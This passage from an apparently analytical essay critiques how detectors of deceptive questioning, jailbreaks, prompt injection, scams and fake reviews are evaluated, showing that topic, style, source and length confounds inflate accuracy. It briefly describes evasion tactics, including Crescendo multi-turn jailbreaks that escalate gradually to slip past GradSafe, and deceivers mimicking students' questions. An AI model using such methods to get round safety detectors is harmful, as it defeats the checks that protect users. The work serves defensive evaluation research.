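This limits every detector that relies on text alone. Let q(x) be the share of deceptive users among everyone who would produce conversation x. The detector must treat all these users alike. If it flags x, it is wrong about a share 1 − q(x) of them, and if it doesn't, it is wrong about a share q(x). Its error on x is therefore at least the smaller of these two shares, and averaging that minimum over all conversations gives the lowest possible error rate.

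Suppose 20% of deceptive conversations are indistinguishable from 1% of innocent ones, and a detector perfectly separates the rest. In 100,000 conversations of which 100 are deceptive, it catches 80 with no false alarms. To catch the other 20, it must also flag 999 innocent conversations. The detector's AUC is 0.999, so a developer looking only at AUC would hardly notice the problem.

How often this happens is an empirical question. Two people rarely write the same 20 messages by chance, and a long conversation gives a deceiver more chances to make a mistake, so the limit could be low for long chats. But a deceiver who knows what chemistry students ask can raise it by copying their questions and inventing a student's background.

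Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, concludes that safety systems need information from outside the chat. He proposes verifying users' identity or credentials before answering sensitive questions, since users can easily fabricate context in a conversation. He estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Verification would help distinguish the nurse from an impostor, but it wouldn't reveal what a verified nurse intends. It also exposes users to surveillance, a risk Wybitul acknowledges.

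### Aiming at risk instead

One could reply that a detector need not determine intent. A chatbot developer mainly wants to prevent harm, and a bomb-maker can use an answer equally well whether the chatbot wrote it for a bomb-maker or a student.

OpenAI has moved its safety training in this direction. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of why judging intent from wording is unreliable. An earlier model, o3, fully answered a request for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same details. Under the new policy, the test is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. In a controlled comparison on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the model trained this way gave safer answers to requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally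 safe answers to the rest. Stated intent still counts, so a user who announces a plan to blow up a building should be refused even harmless general information.

A detector of risk needs different labels, as these examples show.

| Conversation | Label by deceptive purpose | Label by risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A student asks five questions whose answers together would help build a bomb | Negative | Positive |
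| A bomb-maker asks the same five questions | Positive | Positive |
| A bomb-maker asks covert questions but learns only what any school textbook contains | Positive | Negative |
| A user openly asks for forbidden instructions and gets them | Negative | Positive |

Identical transcripts now have identical labels, so the limit from the previous section disappears. Part of the difficulty remains, because someone must still decide how much risk is too much. In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude to weigh how severe a harm would be and how likely it is, given the plausible reasons for a request. It notes that a question about child predators' tactics could come from a malicious actor or a worried parent. This judgment still includes intent, but as an estimate about everyone who might send the message.

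The new labels can also make a detector look better without changing anything for its users. If a nurse's questions about lethal doses are labeled positive, flagging the nurse no longer counts as a false alarm. The false positive rate falls, but the nurse still gets no answer. Developers who label by risk would need to count such users separately. For scams between people, where the deception itself is the harm, risk labels are a poor substitute for deception labels.

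The main advantage of a random chat is that someone who knows the subject can check its label, because the evidence is in the text. In the ratings that Kumar and Cummings collected, deception and danger were almost perfectly correlated, which suggests that their lay raters barely distinguished intent from risk. Ratings like these could not show which of the two a detector had learned.

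## Could the detector be recognising style, topic or length instead of deception?

The two piles that Kumar and Cummings used differ in much more than intent or danger.

| | 60 deceptive sets | 139 sampled sets | 10 handwritten sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Explosives | Film festivals, restaurants, e-readers and many others | Not stated |
| Author | Mistral-7B | A language model playing a user, then human editors | People |
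| Origin of the questions | Five at once, from one prompt | One turn at a time, in reply to a chatbot | Presumably five at once |

The format affects the style. Under some templates, Mistral-7B had to list five things a person must know for the task and write a question about each, which tends to produce five parallel questions. In the example set that Kumar and Cummings print, every question starts with "which" or "what" and contains a clause with "when". Turns in a dialogue are less uniform. The sampled sets come from Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, and in one of their conversations the user says they are in a hurry, asks where to take a girlfriend for dinner, names the city, mentions a nut allergy and finally asks for dessert recipes.

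Length probably differs too, since some of the sampled conversations involve revising emails, schedules or code, which users may paste in. A classifier that read the full text could use all of these cues. This detector gets only seven numbers per set, so it can use a cue only if the cue affects those numbers.

### What the seven features compute

Write e₁ to e₅ for the embeddings of the five questions and t for the embedding of a target topic. Three of the features are geometric:

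coverage = 1 − max cos(eᵢ − t, eⱼ − t), over all pairs with i ≠ j

distance ratio = min ‖eᵢ − t‖ / max ‖eᵢ − t‖

linearity = (λ₁ − λ₂) / (λ₁ + ε)

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix, which are the variances along the two directions in which the questions spread most. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The other four features are the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over the ten pairs of questions.

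Kumar and Cummings intend angular coverage to measure how thoroughly the questions surround the topic, but as written it depends only on the two questions whose directions from the topic are closest. If four questions surround the topic evenly and a fifth repeats the first, coverage is zero.

The distance ratio is 1 when all five questions are equally far from the topic, whether that distance is small or large. For embeddings of length 1, the distance between the topic and a question with similarity s to it is √(2 − 2s). Suppose five questions about pastry have similarities to explosives between 0 and 0.1. Their ratio is 0.95 because they are all roughly equally irrelevant. Five questions with similarities between 0.3 and 0.6 have a ratio of 0.76.

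Linearity is near 1 when the questions spread mostly along one direction and near 0 when they spread equally along two. It measures the shape of the spread, not its size, so a tight set and a loose one can score the same. Four nearly identical questions and one unrelated one also lie roughly along a line, so an innocent chat with a single digression can score close to 1.

The pairwise statistics measure how similar the questions are to each other. Their mean is high for any set of questions on one theme, and parallel phrasing may raise it further.

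None of the formulas has a term for concealment. Linearity and the four pairwise statistics also don't use t, so they contain no information about the subject. These five features stay the same if the whole set of questions rotates from explosives to beekeeping while the angles between the questions stay fixed.

### A themed set and a wandering one

A two-dimensional example shows this. Represent each question by an arrow of length 1, so that the similarity of two questions is the cosine of the angle between them. A deceptive set on one theme has arrows at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees. Four pairs are 10 degrees apart, three are 20, two are 30 and one is 40, so the mean similarity is

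(4 × 0.985 + 3 × 0.940 + 2 × 0.866 + 0.766) / 10 = 0.93.

A wandering chat has arrows at 0, 70, 140, 210 and 280 degrees, and the mean cosine between pairs of arrows is −0.25. A benign set on another topic has arrows at 180, 190, 200, 210 and 220 degrees.

| Feature | Deceptive, one theme | Innocent, one theme | Innocent, wandering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean similarity | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.25 |
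| Standard deviation | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Minimum | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.87 |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| Linearity | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

Any classifier that uses only these five features must give the two themed sets the same score. If all its negative examples move between topics, it can end up equivalent to the single-topic rule, which flags every beekeeper.

The example is deliberately extreme. A mean similarity of −0.25 is the lowest possible for five arrows of equal length, and unrelated questions in a real embedding space usually have similarities around zero. The sampled chats may also change topic much less than the example does. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues planned each conversation around an assigned topic and persona, so if each set comes from a single conversation, many of the negative examples have their own theme.

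### Which topic vector does an innocent chat get?

Coverage and the distance ratio both require a topic t. This is presumably the bomb-making task for the deceptive sets, but Kumar and Cummings do not say what it is for the innocent sets.

Each innocent set could have its own topic. None of the seven features would then depend on the subject, and an innocent set with the same arrangement around its topic as a deceptive set would get the same score. This version also needs a way to choose a topic for each chat, and the choice isn't obvious when a conversation moves from restaurants to desserts.

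The other possibility is that t is explosives for every set. Coverage then contains information about the subject. If the embeddings have length 1 and all five questions have the same similarity s to the topic, the formula simplifies to

coverage = (1 − p) / (2 − 2s),

where p is the highest similarity between any two of the questions. The values of p and s below are made up but plausible.

| Set | Topic vector | p | s | Coverage |
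| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive | Explosives | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Innocent, one theme | Its own theme | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Innocent, one theme | Explosives | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Innocent, wandering | Explosives | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

The last row has nearly the same coverage as the first, even though a wandering chat does not surround explosives in any useful sense, so coverage alone would not distinguish them. But the network also receives p, and it could use p and coverage to calculate s, the closeness of the questions to explosives. That would help the beekeeper but not a chemistry student, whose questions are about as close to explosives as the bomb-maker's.

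With individual topics, the detector can recognize a tight theme, and with a fixed topic it can also recognize the subject of explosives. It can respond to intent only if deceivers arrange their questions differently from innocent people who ask about the same subject. They might do so by covering more aspects of the task, for instance, but no comparison in the study tests whether they arrange their questions differently.

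### Why the existing tests do not settle it

Kumar and Cummings tested the detector on reworded and shortened question sets, but they changed both piles in the same way, so a detector of themes would pass these tests too. Five questions about explosives still share a theme after rewording. Shortening also preserves the difference between the piles. With only the first three arrows of each set in the example above, the mean similarity is 0.97 for the themed sets and −0.03 for the wandering one.

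The false positive rate was 20% on shortened sets and 9% on full ones, which fits the theme explanation fairly well. The subject has less time to change in three turns, so a shortened chat should look more like a themed set. But this is weak evidence, because a detector of real deception would also make more mistakes with less information.

The ten handwritten sets could have helped answer this if each keeps to one theme, but Kumar and Cummings don't say whether they do. Only about three of the sets are likely to be in the test data, and there are no separate results for them. The detector flagged four controls, so it may have flagged all three. Even if it flagged none, a detector that wrongly flags half of all themed innocent sets would still flag none of the three one time in eight.

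The confound is therefore inferred from how Kumar and Cummings built their data, and nobody has demonstrated it on this detector. The detector may well respond to something specific to covert questioning, and the published results are compatible with either explanation.

### The same problem in other detectors

Research on human lies has relied heavily on data with this flaw. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of research on detecting deception in text. About a quarter of them, 74, used the same collections of hotel reviews. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, while paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the fake ones, so a classifier can do well by recognizing which website a review came from. Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations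 in fake review detection*, ran an experiment that controlled for the origin of the reviews and whether the reviewer owned the product.

Language models can also be recognised from their text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave five chatbots prompts from the same collection and trained a classifier to identify which chatbot wrote each answer. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Subject matter cannot explain this, because the prompts came from the same collection. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the answers.

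Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, found that heavier rewriting can hide which model wrote a text while leaving other traces of its source. One classifier named the correct model for 98.7% of passages about financial risk, but for only 29.0% after a model rewrote them in the style of company filings. A second classifier still separated the rewritten passages from human ones with an AUC above 0.9999. Armstrong notes that the generated texts were summaries and the human texts were extracts, so the second classifier may be recognising the type of document instead of the author.

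These findings apply most directly to classifiers that read text. Kumar and Cummings's design has an advantage here because its seven geometric features carry far less stylistic information. But compressing text into embeddings doesn't guarantee that a detector will ignore style or domain. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) trained a detector on sentence embeddings of standalone prompts to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system processes. On realistic documents such as emails, the detector flagged nearly all the harmless ones. Biswas concluded that it "was detecting domain, not injection" and dropped it from the study.

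### Holding out a whole dataset

Fomin (2026) measured the problem most thoroughly, in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Fomin combined 18 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary prompts, with about 105,000 examples in total, 47% of them malicious. The detector was a linear probe that read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, at the end of the user's message.

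The standard way to test such a detector is cross-validation. Fomin split the data randomly into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating through all five, and got an AUC of 0.996. But a random split puts examples from every dataset in both training and testing, so a detector can score higher by recognizing which dataset an example came from. Fomin therefore also used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which holds out each dataset in turn for testing and trains on the rest. The AUC fell to 0.912. It also fell for three other models, with drops across all four ranging from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

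Six datasets have official test sets, which show how much individual sources vary.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with it held out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Malicious and benign prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Malicious and benign prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Benign office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
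| SafeGuard | Malicious and benign prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Malicious and benign prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The Enron row matters most for choosing negative examples. All these emails are benign, so every error is a false alarm. The false positive rate was 0.8% when the detector had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it had not. The two figures come from different samples of the emails, but that can hardly explain a twentyfold difference. The rate on Dolly, a held-out collection of ordinary instructions, was only 0.4%. Duplicates may have helped the detector on some held-out benign sources, because 10.5% of examples, all of them benign, were exact copies of prompts in another dataset.

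Of the 17 datasets in this test (Fomin merged two related ones), six contain only malicious examples and five contain only benign ones, so identifying the source of one of these examples also identifies its label. The gap also appears in datasets that contain both classes. It averaged 12.5 points of accuracy across five of them, excluding a sixth that was 95% malicious. Including the sixth raises the average to 41.1 points.

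Fomin then tested whether a classifier could use the model's activations to identify which of the 18 datasets an example came from. With the raw activations that the main detector used, it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Accuracy was 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many components, each of which ideally represents one concept.

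To find out which features depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full detector with its weight when one dataset was missing. The retention of feature j is

rⱼ = min over datasets i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the full weight and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the weight without dataset i. A feature whose weight falls from 2 to 0.06 when one dataset leaves has a retention of 3%, and Fomin found a feature with that value. Counting retention below 50% as a shortcut, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. The cutoff matters a lot. On the Llama model, the share is 14% with a cutoff of 30% and 56% with a cutoff of 70%.

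Simple checks would have missed some of these shortcuts. Eight of the Llama model's 14 were active about as often on malicious examples as on benign ones. The other six separated the classes well, so they looked like good evidence of an attack, but that separation depended on which datasets were included.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap:

- Training the detector so that its features do not reveal the dataset improved results by 0.4 points.
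- Reweighting examples by dataset size, in two versions, lowered them by 1.0 and 0.5 points, and reweighting by attack category lowered them by 0.8.
- Balancing the classes made almost no difference.
- Deleting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma-3-27B gained 0.7 points.
- Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset made results 1.75 points worse, while removing 16 random directions cost only 0.02.

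The last result suggests that information about the dataset overlaps with information about attacks, so it would be hard to remove one without damaging the other.

The evidence that shortcuts cause the gap is weaker. Deleting the 14 shortcut features from the Llama detector changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry similar information, and Fomin explicitly doesn't claim that these features cause the gap. Part of the gap may arise because holding out a dataset can also remove the only examples of a certain kind of attack, which the detector may then miss even if it hasn't learned any shortcut. Leave-one-dataset-out testing doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

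Kumar and Cummings's data are a more extreme case than Fomin's because the source completely determines the label. Leave-one-dataset-out testing isn't possible here because removing the Mistral-7B sets leaves no positive examples to train on, and removing the sampled chats leaves only ten negative ones.

### Tests a researcher can run

One simple test is to train a classifier on only the suspected confound. For length, the classifier would get only the number of words or turns. In the scam data of Adnan and colleagues, a rule that flags conversations longer than eight turns has an AUC of about 0.71, so a text detector trained and tested on that collection should score much higher than 0.71 before anyone concludes that it recognizes scams. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a similar check for position. Its baseline labels an instruction malicious if it appears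 inside a quoted document and benign if it comes after the document. The dataset puts both kinds of instruction in both places so that position alone should not predict the label.

Testing whether the geometric detector is recognising topic would need almost no new code. Kumar and Cummings already calculated the similarity S(Q, T) between a question set and the bomb-making task when they generated the deceptive sets. They could rank the 63 test sets by S(Q, T) alone, then by mean pairwise similarity alone, which measures how closely the questions in a set share a theme, whatever the subject. If either ranking does about as well as the full detector, there is little reason to think the detector picks up anything beyond topic or shared theme. With 18 deceptive and 45 innocent sets, an AUC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.05, so only large differences in AUC would be informative.

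The simple classifier's result doesn't settle whether the detector relies on the same cue. The detector might combine length with other cues even if the simple classifier does poorly, and it may ignore an available cue even if the simple classifier does well. Comparing conversations that share the suspected property, such as the scam data's chats of eight turns or fewer, gives better evidence.

A provenance classifier, such as the one Fomin used to identify datasets, tests whether the detector's inputs reveal their source. When each source has only one label, the test has to compare sources within a class, since otherwise classifying provenance would be the same as classifying deception. For the geometric study, one could try to separate the ten handwritten innocent sets from the 139 sampled ones using only the seven features. Success would show that the features carry information about the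 source even when intent is the same.

Training a classifier to tell two collections apart would not show how much their differences harm a deception detector. Biswas trained classifiers to distinguish one collection of attacks from each of three others and got AUCs between 0.99 and 1.00, yet existing detectors performed well on one of the three. Almost any two collections may be distinguishable, so a high score is a reason to investigate further.

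Testing a detector on a source excluded entirely from its training measures the damage more directly. The drop in performance varies widely between fields and methods. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a comparison of detectors of AI-written text, reports losses of 5 to 30 AUC points when detectors trained on one collection are tested on another. In one direction, the weakest detector scored 0.634, while a fine-tuned language model scored 0.966. In the deception research that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, testing on a different dataset lowered accuracy by an average of 4.7 points, but researchers had tested only 24% of the models this way.

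Kumar and Cummings could run part of this test by freezing their detector and trying it on innocent chats from a new source, but this would measure only the false positive rate. Testing recall the same way would require deceptive sets written by another model or, better, by people.

The most direct test uses innocent question sets that each keep to one subject, some about beekeeping and some about the chemistry of explosives. If the detector flags the beekeeping sets nearly as often as deceptive sets from bomb-makers, it is recognising that the questions share a subject. If it flags the innocent explosives sets but not the beekeeping sets, it is recognising the topic of explosives. If it flags neither and still catches the bomb-makers' sets, the case that it recognises deception becomes much stronger.

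## What happens to measured accuracy when the benign conversations are changed?

Kumar and Cummings do not report testing their detector on different benign conversations. Other researchers have replaced the benign conversations while keeping the detector the same. In the clearest of these experiments, a detector that had seemed nearly perfect flagged almost everyone.

### From synthetic chats to real ones

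Sheta, Deuja and colleagues test GradSafe, a jailbreak detector, in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* GradSafe pairs the user's text with the reply "Sure" and computes a gradient, a list of numbers measuring how strongly each of the model's parameters affects the probability of that reply. Unsafe requests tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe scores a new text by the cosine similarity between its gradient and an average gradient from known unsafe prompts.

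Sheta and colleagues apply GradSafe to conversations by scoring every run of up to three consecutive user turns and keeping the highest score. They also try scoring all the user's turns at once. The benign test conversations are not used to build the detector, so replacing them can change only the measured results and the choice of threshold.

The 537 attacks are human-written jailbreaks, each spread over several turns. The first benign set is the 183 synthetic chats about cooking, travel and similar subjects. The second is 2,000 WildChat conversations, which the researchers sampled to match the attacks in number of turns. They set each threshold to get the best F1 score with the synthetic chats, then applied it unchanged to WildChat. The share of attacks caught is calculated here from their F1 scores.

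| Scoring | Benign conversations | AUC | Attacks caught | Benign flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-turn windows | Synthetic | 0.98 | 97.8% | 8.7% |
| Three-turn windows | WildChat | 0.76 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| Whole conversation | Synthetic | 0.98 | 96.6% | 15.3% |
| Whole conversation | WildChat | 0.74 | 96.6% | 90.7% |

With three-turn windows, the threshold performs even worse than the ranking. It flags 525 attacks and 1,817 WildChat conversations, so only 22.4% of the flagged conversations are attacks. Attacks make up 21.2% of this test set, so a flagged conversation is barely more likely to be an attack than one picked at random.

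Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses most of the attacks. When the threshold is set so that the detector flags 10% of WildChat conversations, it catches 40% of the attacks.

Some of the other reported drops reflect a change in the share of attacks in the test set. Average precision, which summarizes how precise the alarms are across thresholds, fell from 0.995 to 0.428. But attacks make up 75% of the test set with synthetic chats and 21% of the one with WildChat, so random ranking would score about 0.75 on the first and 0.21 on the second. The synthetic test also encourages a low threshold, because it has three attacks that could be missed for every benign chat that could be wrongly flagged. AUC doesn't depend on the ratio of attacks to benign chats, so its fall is better evidence that the real chats are harder.

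Testing only on synthetic chats would also have missed a difference between detector designs. On those chats, scoring three turns at a time and scoring the whole conversation gave nearly equal AUCs. On WildChat, shorter windows did better, and scoring each turn separately did best, with an AUC of 0.81.

Earlier sections gave reasons to think that random real chats are too easy a comparison. Here they were a harder test than clean synthetic chats. Both can be true, because a random sample of real chats can be much harder than synthetic ones and still contain few conversations that closely resemble an attack.

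### Length, contamination and the choice of attacks

The two benign sets differ in length as well as realism. The synthetic chats are mostly two turns long, while 63% of the WildChat sample has four or more user turns. Because the detector keeps the highest score from any window, longer conversations have more chances to trigger it. If every window had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a chat with two windows would have a 9.8% chance of at least one, and a chat with ten windows would have a 40% chance.

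Two results suggest that conversation length is not the main cause. Scoring the whole conversation at once gives one score regardless of length, yet its false positive rate rose just as sharply. And when Sheta and colleagues looked only at conversations with seven or more user turns, the AUC with three-turn windows was 0.84, compared with 0.76 for all lengths. The shorter real chats therefore seem at least as hard to separate from attacks as the long ones. Applying the synthetic threshold to the 740 WildChat conversations with two or three user turns would check this directly.

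Contamination is another possible explanation. The researchers checked the WildChat sample by hand and found jailbreak templates, roleplay that tested the model's safety rules and other adversarial-looking text. They kept these conversations as part of real traffic. Under the earlier correction for hidden positives, if 10% of the sample were attacks like the known ones, the true AUC would be 0.79 and the true false positive rate would still be 90%. Attacks would have to make up 46% of the sample to bring the AUC back up to 0.98, and 92% to bring the false positive rate down to 8.7%.

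So most of the gap probably comes from what real users write. WildChat includes emotionally intense, adversarial-looking and policy-sensitive discussion, which the synthetic chats lack. Sheta and colleagues tried three remedies, and none helped. One estimated and removed the gradient directions typical of benign chats, which lowered the AUC from 0.78 to 0.70 in a small pilot. They conclude that the structure of benign conversation overlaps with the signal from attacks.

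Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.45 on the same test, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch of task, because the classifier looks for categories of harmful content while the attackers hide their aim. A different problem with WildChat may also have lowered the score, since some of its users openly ask for forbidden material. Llama Guard correctly flags these requests, but the test counts them as false alarms.

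Changing the attacks affected the results even more than changing the benign chats. Sheta and colleagues replaced the handwritten jailbreaks with 149 successful ones from Crescendo, an automated method that begins with harmless questions and gradually escalates. The AUC with three-turn windows fell from 0.76 to 0.31 against the same 2,000 WildChat conversations. The detector ranked most of these attacks below ordinary chats because the attacker's questions were neutral and formal, and the harmful content appeared only in the model's replies.

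Part of this second fall may again be due to length. The WildChat sample matched the handwritten attacks in length, but the Crescendo attacks are shorter, averaging about three user turns, so the benign chats had more windows that could score high. Length cannot be the full explanation, because scoring the whole conversation at once gave an AUC of 0.32.

The Crescendo result counts against using GradSafe to detect coordinated intent, since these attacks hide their purpose better than blunt ones do. The 0.98 on synthetic chats may have reflected how aggressive or suspicious the text sounded. Testing with realistic negatives exposed part of that problem, and the rest appeared when the positives changed.

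### Innocent conversations that open like scams

Adnan and colleagues' scam detector was tested with a milder change to the benign conversations. It wrongly flagged 4 of 150 benign conversations (2.7%) and 5 of 76 benign conversations that open the way a scam might (6.6%). If the two sets were equally difficult, a gap at least this large in this direction would occur by chance about one time in seven.

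The real contrast may be sharper, because the original 150 include 15 conversations that the researchers wrote to look like scams. One passage of the study describes the 2.7% as a rate on generic dialogue, but its summary of errors attributes the remaining false alarms to benign conversations deliberately shaped like scams. All four were wrong-number exchanges in which a stranger kept the conversation going, which sounds more like the handwritten set than like general dialogue. If all four belong to the 15, the detector wrongly flagged 4 of the 15 scam-like conversations and none of the other 135.

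| | Ordinary conversations flagged | Scam-like conversations flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As reported | 4 of 150 (2.7%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| With the 15 handwritten ones moved | 0 of 135 (0%) | 9 of 91 (9.9%) |

The 95% intervals for the false-alarm rate would be 0 to 2.8% for ordinary conversations and 5.3 to 17.7% for scam-like ones. If false alarms were equally likely in both groups, all nine would fall in the scam-like group only about once in 4,600 times. This regrouping is based on one line in a summary of errors, so anyone who wants to rely on it would need to check the published conversations first.

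The 76 conversations cover eight situations. The detector flagged two of the ten wrong-number chats and one conversation each about family emergencies, finance or cryptocurrency, and gift-card purchases. It flagged none of the 38 involving recruiters, bank alerts, marketplaces or customer support. Each situation has only nine or ten conversations, so most of these differences could be due to chance. But wrong-number chats caused false alarms in both sets, so a developer could look for more of them.

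Besides having different openings, the 76 conversations contain no links, phone numbers, email addresses or impersonated brands. Adnan and colleagues left these out so that the detector would have to judge the dialogue itself. Normally, a component called the verifier checks such details and can clear an innocent sender. Without the verifier, the false positive rate on the original 150 conversations rose from 2.7% to 6.7%, almost the same as on the 76. Some of the difference between the sets could therefore come from the missing details. Leaving them out could also have lowered the false positive rate, because a suspicious link can itself cause an alarm.

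The results for both the shortest and the longer conversations suggest that this detector does not rely on length. These counts are calculated from the percentages that Adnan and colleagues report.

| Turns in the conversation | Scams caught | Benign conversations flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 or fewer | 26 of 27 | 3 of 94 |
| 9 to 14 | 42 of 42 | 1 of 20 |
| 15 or more | 58 of 59 | 0 of 36 |

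The detector flagged none of the 36 longest benign conversations, which it would have flagged most often if it were relying on length to detect deception. With only 36 conversations, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 9.6%. The study calls the four falsely flagged conversations unusually long in one place, but elsewhere gives their length as six to nine turns, which is close to the benign median and consistent with the counts.

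People also find innocent conversations hard to recognize. Adnan and colleagues asked 100 participants to judge 12 conversations without help. Participants correctly identified scams 73.5% of the time but innocent conversations only 49.5%, with "not sure" counted as wrong. The conversations that divided participants most were often innocent. A benign set limited to obviously innocent conversations would leave out cases where a warning system could help or annoy users most.

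### Fake hotel reviews

Researchers studying fake reviews had the same problem more than a decade earlier, with hotel reviews that many later deception studies reused. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) paid 400 online workers a dollar each to write a glowing fake review of one of 20 Chicago hotels, then compared the fakes with 400 reviews from TripAdvisor.

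The genuine reviews were all five-star reviews of the same 20 hotels as the fakes, with a similar distribution of lengths. The researchers excluded first-time reviewers, whose reviews are more likely to be fake, and chose popular hotels partly because fraudsters have less to gain there. Their best classifier, which used words, word pairs and psychological word categories, was right 89.8% of the time on hotels it had not seen in training. Three students who judged a subset of the reviews were right between 53% and 62% of the time.

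This matching removes hotel, rating and length as easy cues, but the reviews still differ in source. Some came from travelers who chose to post them, and others from paid workers who had half an hour to imagine a stay.

Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, tried the same approach on Yelp, which filters out reviews that its secret algorithm flags as suspicious but leaves them publicly visible. They treated filtered reviews as fake and unfiltered ones as genuine, and used only four- and five-star reviews of popular Chicago hotels. They also trained classifiers on the paid fakes and tested them on the Yelp reviews. For each case, the table gives the better of two results, one using single words and the other using both single words and word pairs.

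| Fake reviews in training | Genuine reviews in training | Test reviews | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid workers | TripAdvisor | Same sources | 88.8% |
| Yelp, filtered | Yelp, unfiltered | Same sources | 67.6% |
| Paid workers | TripAdvisor | Yelp, same 20 hotels | 53.1% |
| Paid workers | Yelp, unfiltered | Yelp, same 20 hotels | 54.9% |
| Paid workers | Yelp, unfiltered | Yelp, other hotels | 53.2% |

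The fall from 88.8 to 67.6% does not show the effect of the negatives alone, because both the fake and the genuine reviews changed. The third and fourth rows come closer to showing it, because they use the same paid fakes and the same 20 hotels and differ mainly in the genuine reviews used for training. Taking those reviews from Yelp, the site where the classifier would be used, raised accuracy by less than two points. The paid fakes did not resemble the fakes on Yelp, and better negatives could not compensate for that.

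The classifier in the fourth row may even have learned a new shortcut. Its genuine training reviews all came from Yelp and its fakes all came from elsewhere, so it could have treated anything typical of Yelp as a sign that a review was genuine. Every test review came from Yelp, and the classifier caught only 35% of the fakes. That result fits this explanation, but the classifier caught about as few when its genuine training reviews came from TripAdvisor.

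To find out why the paid fakes were easier to detect, Mukherjee and colleagues compared word frequencies using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no words. It was 0.27 between the paid fakes and TripAdvisor reviews, but about 0.12 between filtered and unfiltered Yelp hotel reviews. They concluded that the paid workers had not faked very well, perhaps because they knew little about the hotels and had no stake in the result. Lack of effort is a plausible explanation, but ordinary differences between the workers and TripAdvisor users would also increase the divergence.

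The Yelp labels are uncertain too, because nobody outside the company knows why the algorithm filtered a given review. Adding features of the reviewer's behavior, such as the number of reviews posted in a day, raised accuracy to about 86%, so the algorithm may rely mostly on behavior. In that case, the 67.6% partly measures how well wording predicts Yelp's decisions, and the accuracy on actual fakes could be higher or lower.

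Barsever, Steyvers and Neftci (2022), in *Building and benchmarking the motivated deception corpus*, removed the difference in authors by having each student write two true stories and one false one on a topic, in a game that paid players for fooling another player. A classifier design that had been 93.6% accurate on the hotel reviews was 53.9% accurate on a balanced sample of these stories. This drop would be expected if the earlier classifier had mostly recognized the authors. However, the false texts had again changed along with the true ones. The stories were much shorter, about 30 words instead of more than 100, and the liars had a reason to try harder.

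### Negatives from general chat rooms

The closest precedent for random benign dialogues comes from research on online grooming, in which an adult builds trust with a child to abuse them. In 2012, the organizers of PAN, a research competition in text analysis, released a large collection of chats for grooming detection. According to *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021), the grooming chats came from an organization whose adult volunteers had posed as children to help catch offenders, and the other chats came from public chat channels and Omegle, a website that connected random strangers.

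The organizers did include some difficult negatives. Omegle users often had sexual conversations with other consenting adults, so a detector could not simply flag sexual language. Vogt and colleagues therefore kept these negatives in their own dataset.

They object that the two classes still differ in ways unrelated to grooming. Every grooming chat, and no other chat, involved a volunteer pretending to be a child. The non-grooming chats also contain hardly any close relationships. The only intimate ones are between strangers on Omegle, so a detector has no examples of affectionate messages between people who know each other well. Vogt and colleagues warn that this could cause false alarms. A detector used on children's phones would have to classify many such messages from parents, friends and partners.

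Length is another problem. The competition data consists of fragments, because its organizers cut conversations at every pause longer than 25 minutes and dropped fragments with over 150 messages. Vogt and colleagues obtained complete versions of the grooming chats, which average 2,075 messages, but found no complete negative chats, so their negatives are fragments averaging 36 messages.

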